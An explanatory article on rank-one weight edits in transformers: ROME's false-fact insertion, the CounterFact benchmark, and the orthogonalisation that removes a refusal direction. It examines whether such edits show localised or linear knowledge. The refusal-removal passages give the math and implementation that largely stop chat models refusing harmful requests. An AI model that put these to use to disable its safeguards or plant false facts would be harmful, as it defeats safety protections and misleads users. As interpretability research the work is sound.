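# Rank-one weight edits as evidence for linear, localised knowledge and behaviour in language models

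## What a rank-one edit is and what it could show

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and stored in matrices. A rank-one edit changes one of those matrices without further training. A researcher multiplies two vectors to produce a grid of numbers, then adds that grid to the matrix.

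Two uses of such edits have drawn attention because the change looks small compared with its effect. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters a single matrix in the middle of a model such as OpenAI's GPT-2 XL. The edit can make the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, removed one direction from the output of every layer in open chat models, which then largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

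Researchers disagree about how far rank-one edits support the claim that a fact was stored in the one matrix that was edited, or that refusal is a single direction. Part of the difficulty is that "located" and "linear" each cover several ideas, and an edit can be good evidence for one without being evidence for another.

### Where the edits act

The models in both studies are transformers, the design behind today's chat assistants. A transformer keeps a running vector for each input token, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL this vector has 1,600 entries. It starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token, and each layer adds its output to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, writes the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the embedding and everything the layers up to that point have added. A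 later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to talk about what one layer contributed, or to pick a direction in the 1,600-dimensional space and measure how far the stream points along it.

Each layer adds two things. The first comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. At each position, attention computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted mix of information from them. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", attention has to carry anything the model computes at "Needle" to "downtown", where the model must produce the name of a city.

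The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and has two matrices. In GPT-2 XL, the first matrix expands the position's vector from 1,600 entries to 6,400, a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, and the second matrix, the down-projection, reduces the result to 1,600 entries. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular reading in which the first matrix holds a collection of pattern detectors. Each detector's activation sets the weight of one column of the down-projection, and the output is the weighted sum of those columns. On this reading, an MLP layer resembles a lookup table with soft matching, in which the input pattern is the key and the layer returns the corresponding value.

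ROME edits the down-projection of one MLP layer. The refusal edit, weight orthogonalisation, changes every matrix whose output goes into the residual stream: the embeddings and each layer's attention and MLP output matrices.

### What makes a change rank-one

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. GPT-2 XL's down-projection has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so its rank is at most 1,600. Trained MLP matrices seem to reach the maximum rank their dimensions allow. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports full rank for both MLP matrices in all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, a smaller model of the same family.

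The outputs of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of a single vector. Multiplying each entry of a column vector a by each entry of a row vector bᵀ produces such a matrix, written abᵀ. With a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 0, 1), its rows are (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2), and the second is twice the first. A rank-one edit adds a matrix of this kind to the existing matrix W, giving W + abᵀ. The change has rank one, but the edited matrix still has high rank.

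For the down-projection in GPT-2 XL, a has 1,600 entries and b has 6,400, so about 8,000 numbers determine a change that can alter all 10.24 million entries of the matrix.

The effect on any input x is easy to write down:

(W + abᵀ)x = Wx + a(bᵀx)

For an input x, the edited matrix returns its old output plus a multiple of a, where the multiple is the dot product of b and x. So b determines which inputs trigger the change, and a determines what is added. If x is orthogonal to b, the output doesn't change. In ROME, b responds to the activation that represents the Space Needle, and a adds what the model needs to answer "Paris". In weight orthogonalisation, a is the refusal direction, and b is set so that the edit cancels the matrix's original output along that direction.

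"Small" here means that the change has few degrees of freedom, though it may change many weights. Even so, 8,000 adjustable numbers give a lot of freedom when the target is one new answer to one kind of prompt. The refusal edit has less freedom, because the existing weights determine the rest of the edit once a researcher has chosen a single direction, but it changes every layer of the model.

### Controllability, mediation and storage

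Interpretability researchers often describe their results more strongly than their methods justify. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the reported evidence supported. For rank-one edits, it helps to distinguish three claims.

Controllability is the weakest claim. It means that a change at some place in the model can produce a behaviour, whatever that place does in the unedited model. Every successful edit establishes this for the tested prompts. Joshi and colleagues, who use the term "control handle", point out that a vector that reliably shifts a model towards refusal may mix several concepts, may be one of many that would work, and may act through a shortcut that the model does not ordinarily use.

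Mediation means that the unedited model itself uses the place or direction to carry the information behind the behaviour. Evidence for mediation therefore has to involve the model's own activity. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used before they edited anything, corrupts the subject of a prompt, restores one internal state at a time, and measures how far the right answer comes back. Another method is to remove something that the model normally produces. The refusal edit does this, so it bears on mediation more directly than ROME, which inserts a vector that the model did not previously use.

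Storage is the claim that the weights at a particular place in a model hold the information on which a fact or behaviour depends. A place can mediate an answer without storing it. Just before GPT-2 XL outputs "Seattle", the residual stream at the last token must carry some equivalent of "Seattle", and restoring that state brings the answer back. Meng and colleagues found such a late site and called its importance unsurprising. The effect of restoring this state does not show that the last layers store the fact behind the answer.

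A stereo is a fair comparison. Splicing a tape player into the speaker wire changes what comes out of the speakers, but the wire had only carried music, not stored it. Plugging the tape player into an empty socket at the back also changes the sound, even though no music had ever come through that socket.

A direction in the residual stream has no weights of its own, so the refusal direction cannot store anything. Some set of weights must detect that a request is harmful and push the stream along that direction. An edit that blocks the direction at every layer does not show which weights do this.

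### Localised where, and linear in what sense

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) sorts earlier work on localisation by whether it singles out whole layers or matrices, directions in activation space, or individual neurons. Edits can be sorted the same way, since a fact or behaviour may be localised in a layer, in a direction, or in a few weights, and none of these implies the others. ROME edits one layer but can alter every weight in the matrix it changes, while weight orthogonalisation targets one direction across all layers, so neither edit is evidence that a few weights store a fact or produce a behaviour.

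Even "localised in a direction" needs care, because a search that returns one direction does not show that the model has only one. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with a local approximation. For small changes, the effect of adding a vector to the residual stream is that vector multiplied by a matrix of sensitivities, which records how much each output moves with each activation. If this matrix maps a second vector to zero, or close to it, adding that vector to the first hardly changes the effect, so many different directions will appear to work equally well.

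"Linear" also has more than one sense. Most commonly, it means that a concept is a direction in the residual stream, so that how far the stream points along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and pushing the stream along it changes behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this claim, that it is the best description of all concepts, from a weak version, that it holds for some. They find good support for the weak version and clear counterexamples to the strong one. The refusal edit bears on this sense of "linear".

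Meng and colleagues base ROME on the idea that the down-projection matrix acts as a lookup table of key–value pairs. Multiplying the matrix by the key for a subject returns a vector that holds what the model recalls about that subject. This step is trivially linear, because any matrix is a linear map. The substantive claim is that the inputs behave like keys, distinct enough for an editor to change one entry without changing its neighbours.

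In the strongest sense, "linear" would mean that the whole path from subject to answer is a linear map, so one fixed matrix would take the model's representation of any landmark to its city. That path includes several nonlinear steps, such as the elementwise function inside each MLP layer and the computation of attention weights. Neither edit needs the path to be linear. ROME finds its value vector by numerical optimisation through the rest of the network, adjusting the vector until the model answers "Paris", and this search can succeed even if the path from the edited layer to the output is highly nonlinear.

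### What would tell the claims apart

A successful edit alone is compatible with all three claims. To tell them apart, researchers can edit other places in the model, test related facts, or reverse the statement.

| If the edit shows… | Edits made elsewhere | Related facts | The reversed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | may work just as well | may or may not change | may or may not change |
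| Mediation | should work less well at places that do not carry the information | should change if the model's answer passes through the edited place | should change only if its answer takes the same route |
| Storage | should work less well where the weights do not hold the fact | should change if the model derives them from the edited entry | should change if both statements draw on one record |

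The predictions about storage are weaker than they look. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact equally well. If they are right, a successful edit in a neighbouring layer is not evidence against the predictions. But if edits work across a wide band of layers, success at one of them does not show which layer originally held the fact. A sharper test is to check, for each fact, whether edits work best where tracing locates it.

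An edit may also fail to carry over to related facts. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, a model that finds the country by first looking up the city should now place it in France. But the model may also hold "Space Needle, United States" as a separate entry, which the edit didn't change. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) examines this problem in a model with a built-in memory made of separate units, or experts. One expert dominated the recall of each fact, with a weight of 0.93 to 0.98, and interventions on the wrong expert left recall intact. The researchers then checked whether a two-step question draws on the same expert as the direct question, because only then does one edit change what the two-step question retrieves. In an ordinary transformer, nothing guarantees that the two questions share a store. An edit that fails to carry over is therefore evidence against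 a single shared store, but the model may still use several stores.

The same caution applies to reversal. ROME's edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" each need a separate edit. A lookup table keyed by subject would behave the same way, so the failure is consistent with that kind of storage. But it is evidence against the common idea that the model stores a single record of the fact and uses it in both directions. A behaviour such as refusal has no reversed statement, but the sign of the intervention can be reversed. If a direction mediates refusal, removing it should stop refusals and adding it should produce them. Arditi and colleagues found both effects. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can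 be dangerous".

The storage hypothesis also predicts that overwriting an entry removes the old fact. But Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, conclude that ROME's edits suppress the old fact rather than remove it.

Meng and colleagues take their edits as confirmation that middle MLP layers store facts, and Arditi and colleagues call their direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Hase and colleagues consider such edits weak evidence, because they found almost no relation between whether an edit at a layer succeeds and whether tracing places the fact there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) also concludes that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

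## The algebra of the two edits

Both edits come from short calculations. Some of an edited model's behaviour follows from linear algebra alone and would also occur in a network with random weights. The rest depends on what the model learned, and only that part can be evidence about the model.

### A matrix as a memory

The idea that a matrix can hold a list of associations comes from early models of the brain. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, described one group of neurons projecting to another, where each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activity on its two sides. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of vectors in much the same way. If k₁, k₂ and so on are the keys, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the values that belong to them, the memory is a sum of rank-one matrices:

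W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by a key looks up its value:

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁ᵀk₁) + v₂(k₂ᵀk₁) + …

If every key has length one and the keys are all perpendicular to each other, every term after the first is zero and the result is exactly v₁. If the keys overlap, the result also includes some of v₂. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so GPT-2 XL's down-projection, whose keys have 6,400 dimensions, can store at most 6,400 keys with this kind of perfect recall.

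Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) chose the matrix by least squares instead. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of V, their W minimises the total squared error of WK − V. Recall is exact whenever the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. The keys can't be linearly independent when there are more of them than dimensions, and W is then a compromise, with WK ≈ V.

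This description fits any matrix, including GPT-2 XL's down-projection, which nobody trained to solve this problem. If the keys K are any set of inputs and the values V are the matrix's outputs for them, WK = V holds by definition. The description has empirical content only once someone specifies the keys. Meng and colleagues use the activations inside the MLP layer at the last token of a subject's name.

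### Deriving the ROME update

The rule for changing a single entry comes from work on image generators by Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. (David Bau is also an author of the ROME paper.) The editor wants the key k∗ to return a new value v∗, while the other keys go on returning what they returned before, as nearly as possible. Written out, the new matrix Ŵ should

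minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗

Suppose that the original W was the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the condition that such a W satisfies:

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The constraint adds one term to this condition. It contains a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each entry of the output:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

Subtract the first condition from the second and write C for KKᵀ. The stored values V drop out, leaving (Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ. If C has an inverse, then

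Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

To find Λ, apply both sides to k∗ and require the answer to be v∗:

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The numerator is the gap between the target value and the value the matrix currently returns. The denominator is a single number that scales the change to close this gap exactly. If an implementation produces a denominator close to zero, the update becomes enormous and can wreck the model.

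For any other input x, the edited matrix returns Wx plus some share of that same gap:

Ŵx = Wx + s(x)(v∗ − Wk∗), where s(x) = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀx / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The share s(x) is 1 for k∗ and 0 for an input that the edit does not affect. It depends on the key and on C but not on the new value, so changing the Space Needle's location to Paris affects the same inputs, in the same proportions, as changing it to Rome. Bau and colleagues point out that an editor can compute C once for each model and reuse it.

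The problem never asked for a rank-one change. The change has rank one because there was one constraint. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), the follow-up to ROME, inserts many facts at once by fitting the old and new pairs together. With the new keys as the columns of K₁, the gaps as the columns of R, and C₀ for the old keys, its change to one layer is

RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

R has one column per fact, so the rank of this matrix cannot exceed the number of facts. It equals that number if the new keys are linearly independent and the gaps are too. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) uses this relationship to work out from the weights how many facts an editor changed. The "rank-one" in ROME's name therefore reflects the number of edits requested and is not evidence of how the model stored the fact beforehand. Every row of a rank-one change is a multiple of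 the same vector, though, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer.

The derivation assumed that W was an optimal memory for some set of pairs, but the same formula follows without that assumption. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* treats W as an arbitrary matrix and derives the rank-one change that sends k∗ to v∗ while disturbing the output as little as possible on typical inputs. If the inputs have mean zero and covariance C, this change is the ROME update. Someone who thinks that MLP layers store nothing resembling a fact could therefore still recommend the edit as the least disruptive way to produce a given output. So the formula's success is only weak evidence for the view of W as a memory, which first suggested the formula.

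### A small example

Suppose W is the two-by-two identity matrix and the editor wants the key k∗ = (1, 1) to return v∗ = (1, 3). Suppose also that typical inputs vary more along the first axis than the second, with C diagonal and its entries 4 and 1.

W currently maps k∗ to (1, 1), so the gap to the target is (0, 2). Multiplying k∗ by C⁻¹ divides its first entry by 4 and gives (0.25, 1). The dot product of this vector with k∗ is 1.25, so Λ = (0, 2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6). The change Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6), and the new matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6). Its output for (1, 1) is (1, 3), as required.

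An editor who ignored C, in effect replacing it with the identity, would also hit the target, but with a different matrix.

| | Using C | Ignoring C |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the new matrix | (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6) | (1, 0) and (1, 2) |
| Output for the key (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Change in output for the input (1, 0) | (0, 0.4) | (0, 1) |
| Change in output for the input (0, 1) | (0, 1.6) | (0, 1) |
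| Expected squared disturbance | 3.2 | 5 |

The bottom row is the average squared length of the change in output over typical inputs. Only the second output entry changes. If the edit adds (p, q) to the second row of the weights, an input (x₁, x₂) shifts that entry by px₁ + qx₂, whose average square is 4p² + q². For (1, 1) this is 4 + 1 = 5. For (0.4, 1.6) it is 0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2, the smallest average possible for an edit that meets the target.

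The reduction comes from shifting the edit towards the axis with lower variance. *ManiEdit* (2026) derives the general rule that the size of the update along each principal axis of C is proportional to the key's component on that axis divided by the variance there. In the example, the key has equal components, so the axis with a quarter of the variance receives four times as much of the update.

Inputs along the quiet axis shift more as a result. The input (0, 1), for example, shifts by 1.6 instead of 1. An edit with a small average effect can still have a large effect on a few inputs, and if these belong to subjects resembling the edited one, the average will barely reflect them.

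The weighting also affects how sensitive the edit is to small changes in the key. If another prompt produces (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 1), the share s(x) is 0.6 with C and 0.75 without it. If the prompt produces (0.5, 1), the share is 0.9 with C and still 0.75 without it. Using C therefore makes the edit less sensitive to variation along the busy axis and more sensitive along the quiet one.

### Where the key, the covariance and the value come from

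In a real model the editor has to supply k∗, C and v∗, and each of them involves choices that the algebra leaves open.

To compute the key, Meng and colleagues run the model on text containing the subject. At the subject's last token, they read the 6,400 activations after the nonlinearity in the chosen MLP layer. In GPT-2 XL they use layer 18 of 48, near the centre of the region they had identified by causal tracing. They average the activations over short random texts, generated by the model and placed before the subject, because the activations vary with the preceding words. In the main text they report using 50 such texts of 2 to 10 tokens, but in the implementation notes they report 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. Leaving the texts out lowered the method's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1, and adding longer ones made almost no difference.

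The edit guarantees Ŵk∗ = v∗, but k∗ is an average and need not match the activation in any actual prompt. When a prompt produces a nearby key k, the edit moves the output by s(k) times the gap.

C should summarise the keys of all the memories in the layer, but nobody has a list of them. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 activations collected on Wikipedia articles, using every token, not just the names of subjects. The edit therefore protects the layer's behaviour on ordinary text and gives no special protection to other facts. The estimate is an average, whereas KKᵀ is a sum, but this doesn't matter because multiplying C by a constant scales the numerator and denominator of s(x) equally.

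The value is the hard part. v∗ has to be a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP layer outputs it at "Needle". Between that point and the answer lie some thirty more layers, with their attention and nonlinear functions, and no formula runs backwards through them. Meng and colleagues search for it by gradient descent:

1. Freeze all of the weights, and replace the layer's output at the subject's last token with a vector z of 1,600 adjustable numbers.
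2. Run the rest of the network on the prompt, again with random texts in front, and compute a loss. It is the negative log-probability of "Paris", plus a penalty if the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" drift from what they were.
3. Work out how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry of z, and move z in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat for at most 20 steps, stopping early if the loss falls to 0.05. With no penalty, that corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the new answer.

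The final z becomes v∗, and the formula writes it into the matrix. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one GPU.

In the image generators, a user supplied the target value by copying a region of one generated picture into another, for example a rider's helmet onto a horse's head. The edited layer contained nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues had to find Λ by optimisation. ROME's down-projection is a plain matrix, so Λ has a formula and only v∗ needs optimisation. The algebra also does not depend on how a model generates text. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the many-fact version to models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

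### Removing a direction

Weight orthogonalisation needs neither a key nor an optimised value. Let r be a direction in the residual stream, written as a vector of length one, and let W be a matrix that writes to the stream. For an input t, W adds Wt to the stream. The amount of this output that lies along r is the dot product rᵀWt, a single number, so the part to remove is r times that number:

Wt − r(rᵀWt) = (W − rrᵀW)t

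The edited matrix is W − rrᵀW. In the form W + abᵀ, a is −r and bᵀ is the row vector rᵀW.

The edit acts on each column of W separately. With r = (0.6, 0.8), take the column (5, 0). Its dot product with r is 3, so the edit subtracts 3r = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4). This is at right angles to r, since 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. The edit has changed the second entry from 0 to −2.4. Deleting a direction is the same as setting weights to zero only if the direction lies along a coordinate axis.

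Arditi and colleagues also use a version of this edit that leaves the weights alone. While the model runs, they subtract the r component from the residual stream after every attention and MLP layer, at every token. The two procedures give identical results, and the proof goes one addition at a time. Suppose that the stream x has no r component before some matrix W adds Wt to it. Deleting r afterwards gives

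(x + Wt) − rrᵀ(x + Wt) = x + (W − rrᵀW)t

because rᵀx is zero. That is what the edited matrix would have added, and the new stream has no r component either, so the argument applies again at the next addition. It starts at the embeddings, which the edit has also stripped of r. Both versions of the model then pass the same vector into the first layer, whose attention and MLP compute the same things from it, and so on to the output. No step requires those computations to be linear.

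The proof requires the edit to cover everything that writes to the residual stream, including any positional embeddings and any bias vectors added to a layer's output. If the edit misses one of these, it can write r back into the stream, where later layers can read it.

This edit has the same rank as ROME's but can change far more weights. If all of the writing matrices are placed side by side to form one wide matrix, the change to it is −r times a single long row, so it is rank one and every column of it is a multiple of r. In a model with GPT-2 XL's dimensions, that row would have about 435,000 entries, with 8,000 for each of the 48 layers and the rest for the vocabulary and the positions. The edit could alter nearly 700 million of the model's 1.5 billion weights, compared with 10 million for ROME. ROME's edit to the wide matrix is also a column times a row, but its row is zero outside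 the 6,400 columns of one layer. A low-rank edit is therefore not necessarily confined to one layer.

### What the algebra guarantees

Take any matrix W, any nonzero key k and any value v of the right size. The matrix

W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

sends k to v. This is the ROME update with C left out, and it works just as well if W is full of random numbers or zeros. Hitting the target is therefore no evidence that the matrix stored anything about the subject before the edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes the inference from ROME's success to storage in the edited layer as an interpretability illusion.

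Bau and colleagues used a rank-one edit to make an image generator draw hats on horses in many different poses. The training images had no hats on horses, and the unedited model never drew any, so the edit did not overwrite an existing rule about hats on horses.

Linear algebra doesn't settle whether a suitable v∗ exists. Some vector at "Needle" must make the rest of the network output "Paris". If the editor chose a layer so late that attention no longer carried anything from "Needle" to the end of the prompt, no vector would work. Finding a suitable v∗ shows only that later layers can use information about a city from that position.

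An edit carries over to a paraphrase if the key the model computes there has a share s(x) near 1, and it leaves another subject unchanged if that subject's key has a share near 0. Both depend on the model having learned keys that stay stable across contexts and differ between landmarks. Meng and colleagues wanted inserted facts to show both generalisation and specificity, and on their benchmarks ROME largely achieved this.

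Specificity also requires that an edit to one fact about a subject leave the subject's other facts unchanged, which s(x) cannot measure. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model computes the key at "Needle", before the words about location. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a prompt that begins the same way but asks about the tower's height produces the same key, and the edit adds the same vector. If the model's answer changes for the city but not for the height, it is because later layers use v∗ to answer only the first question. The penalty on "Space Needle is a" pushes the search towards such a vector, but it applies only to that prompt.

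The projection formula is mathematically guaranteed to remove any chosen direction from the residual stream, even a random one, and the proof of equivalence does not depend on the direction having anything to do with refusal. Experiments are needed to show whether removing this particular direction stops the model from refusing, and how much else the model loses.

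## Writing a new fact into one layer

The case for localised facts developed in 2022, when Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, and then used ROME to write false facts there. They reasoned that if such an edit carried over to paraphrases and left other facts unchanged, it would demonstrate a detailed understanding of how the model stores facts.

### Tracing a fact through the model

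Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and put each one through three runs. With "The Space Needle is in downtown", the runs go like this:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual, and the researchers save all of its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so the model loses much of the information about which landmark the prompt mentions.
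3. In the restoration run, they corrupt the subject again but reset one internal state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point normally.

The average probability of the correct answer fell from about 27% in the clean run to about 8.5% in the corrupted run. This drop of 18.6 percentage points is the total effect. The indirect effect of a state is the number of percentage points the probability rises when the researchers restore that state in the corrupted run.

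Restoration had large effects at two sites. The late site, at the end of the prompt in the last layers, was expected. The other, which Meng and colleagues call the early site, was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the total effect. The best layer varied from fact to fact, and choosing the most effective one for each fact raised the average gain at that token to about 11 points.

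The residual stream is a running sum, so restoring it at layer 15 doesn't show whether attention or the MLP layers produced the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. Attention had the larger effect at the end of the prompt.

They restored ten consecutive layers at a time for these figures because restoring the output of one MLP layer had almost no effect. They took this as a sign that the decisive information builds up over many layers. So the tracing results gave no evidence that any single MLP layer carries a fact by itself.

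In a further test, they restored a state at the early site but held the MLP layers at that token to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention fixed in the same way did not produce this difference between layers. The low layers seem to carry the subject's identity, which helps the model only after the middle MLP layers have processed it.

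The pattern has exceptions. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on the word "Madame", so it seems more like a guess based on a French title than a recalled fact about her life. The model gave the right answer an average probability of only 27% across the 1,000 facts, so some of its other correct answers may well be guesses too.

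The early site also appeared with other kinds of noise and in other models, including GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Attention in the first layers played a larger part in those two than in GPT-2 XL.

### The localised factual association hypothesis

To explain the traces, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer receives an input that encodes the subject and returns properties the model has memorised about it. These outputs add up in the residual stream at the subject's last token, and attention in later layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. The hypothesis localises a fact to the middle MLP layers and to the processing of the subject's last token.

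They conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, based on earlier research which found that reordering transformer layers changes a model's behaviour very little.

In the traces, recall involves many layers, but ROME changes only one. If the middle layers are interchangeable, as conjectured, one of them should be able to hold a whole new fact, even if the model originally spread the old fact over several.

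### CounterFact

Meng and colleagues first tested the edits on zsRE, an existing question-answering benchmark. After ROME edits, the model gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time. But zsRE is a weak test for side effects because it uses a randomly chosen unrelated fact, and damage is more likely among subjects that resemble the edited one. Every editor scored within about a point of the unedited model on that test.

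So they built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement. One moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Three main scores measure what happens after the edit:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model considers the new answer more probable than the old one when it reads the edited statement.
- **Generalisation** applies the same comparison to two rewordings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". The paper calls this the paraphrase score.
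- **Specificity** uses ten prompts about other subjects for which the old answer is true, such as the Turkish Historical Society, which also has its headquarters in Ankara. It is the share of prompts on which the old answer still beats the new one. The paper calls this the neighbourhood score.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so two high scores can't make up for a very low one. Two other measures apply to longer generated text. Consistency compares the text's vocabulary with that of Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new answer is true, and fluency falls when the text repeats itself.

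The main scores compare only two answers. A model passes the efficacy test if it gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara, even if it gives Istanbul a higher probability than either. None of the three scores covers the edited subject's other properties, such as when Gazi University opened.

### How the edits scored

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with several other editors. Two, like ROME, change the down-projection of a single MLP layer, but they do it by ordinary training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model gives the new answer, and constrained fine-tuning also limits how far each weight can move. A third method, knowledge neurons, locates a fact much more narrowly, in roughly ten neurons or fewer that seem to express it, and changes only the weights attached to them.

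The researchers used 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J, and did not test knowledge neurons on GPT-J.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
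| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Almost any editor could make the model repeat the new statement, but only ROME did so without either failing on paraphrases or giving neighbouring subjects the new answer too. After fine-tuning, GPT-J preferred the new answer on nearly 90% of the neighbourhood prompts. Constrained fine-tuning protected the neighbours but failed on about half of the paraphrases. ROME lowered specificity by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J.

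The edit usually carried over to paraphrases, but its effect was weaker there. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited statement and 62.7 points on paraphrases.

The generated text suggests that an edit can affect more than the sentence Meng and colleagues optimised. After they edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, it wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, the same mistake it had made before the edit. Other edits changed too much. When they changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. They call this "essence drift".

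Fifteen volunteers also compared text from ROME with text from constrained fine-tuning, across 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The two methods had almost identical automatic fluency scores, so readers evidently noticed a difference that those scores did not reflect.

### Moving the edit around

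In the comparison most relevant to location, Meng and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-2 XL at each combination of layer and token, taking the key from that layer and token each time. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, with generalisation highest at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalised poorly, affected the wrong subjects, or both. Because this pattern resembles the tracing results, Meng and colleagues took it as confirmation that middle MLP layers store facts.

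They also edited attention at layer 33, in the middle of the late site. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gave the new answer when completing the edited sentence. But when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?", it described a symbol of France and placed the French Revolution in Paris. After a ROME edit, it called the tower "the symbol of Rome". This fits the idea that MLP layers recall a fact and late attention only helps to produce the words. But it is weaker evidence than the sweep, because the attention edit used constrained fine-tuning, which had also generalised badly when applied to an MLP layer.

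Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for understanding models, not a practical way to update them. It inserts one fact at a time, in one direction only. They did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They also warn that even after a successful edit, the model will invent plausible details it has no evidence for.

### From one fact to thousands

Applying ROME repeatedly soon degrades a model. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, GPT-J still performed well after up to 10 successive edits but began to deteriorate at 32. After 10,000, efficacy, generalisation and specificity were all close to 50%, about what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give.

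The paper's many-fact method, MEMIT, also spreads each fact over several layers. In GPT-J, these are MLP layers 3 to 8, which tracing had pointed to. For each fact, MEMIT first searches for a residual-stream vector at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. It then edits the layers in order, with layer 3 supplying a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after each step because a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next.

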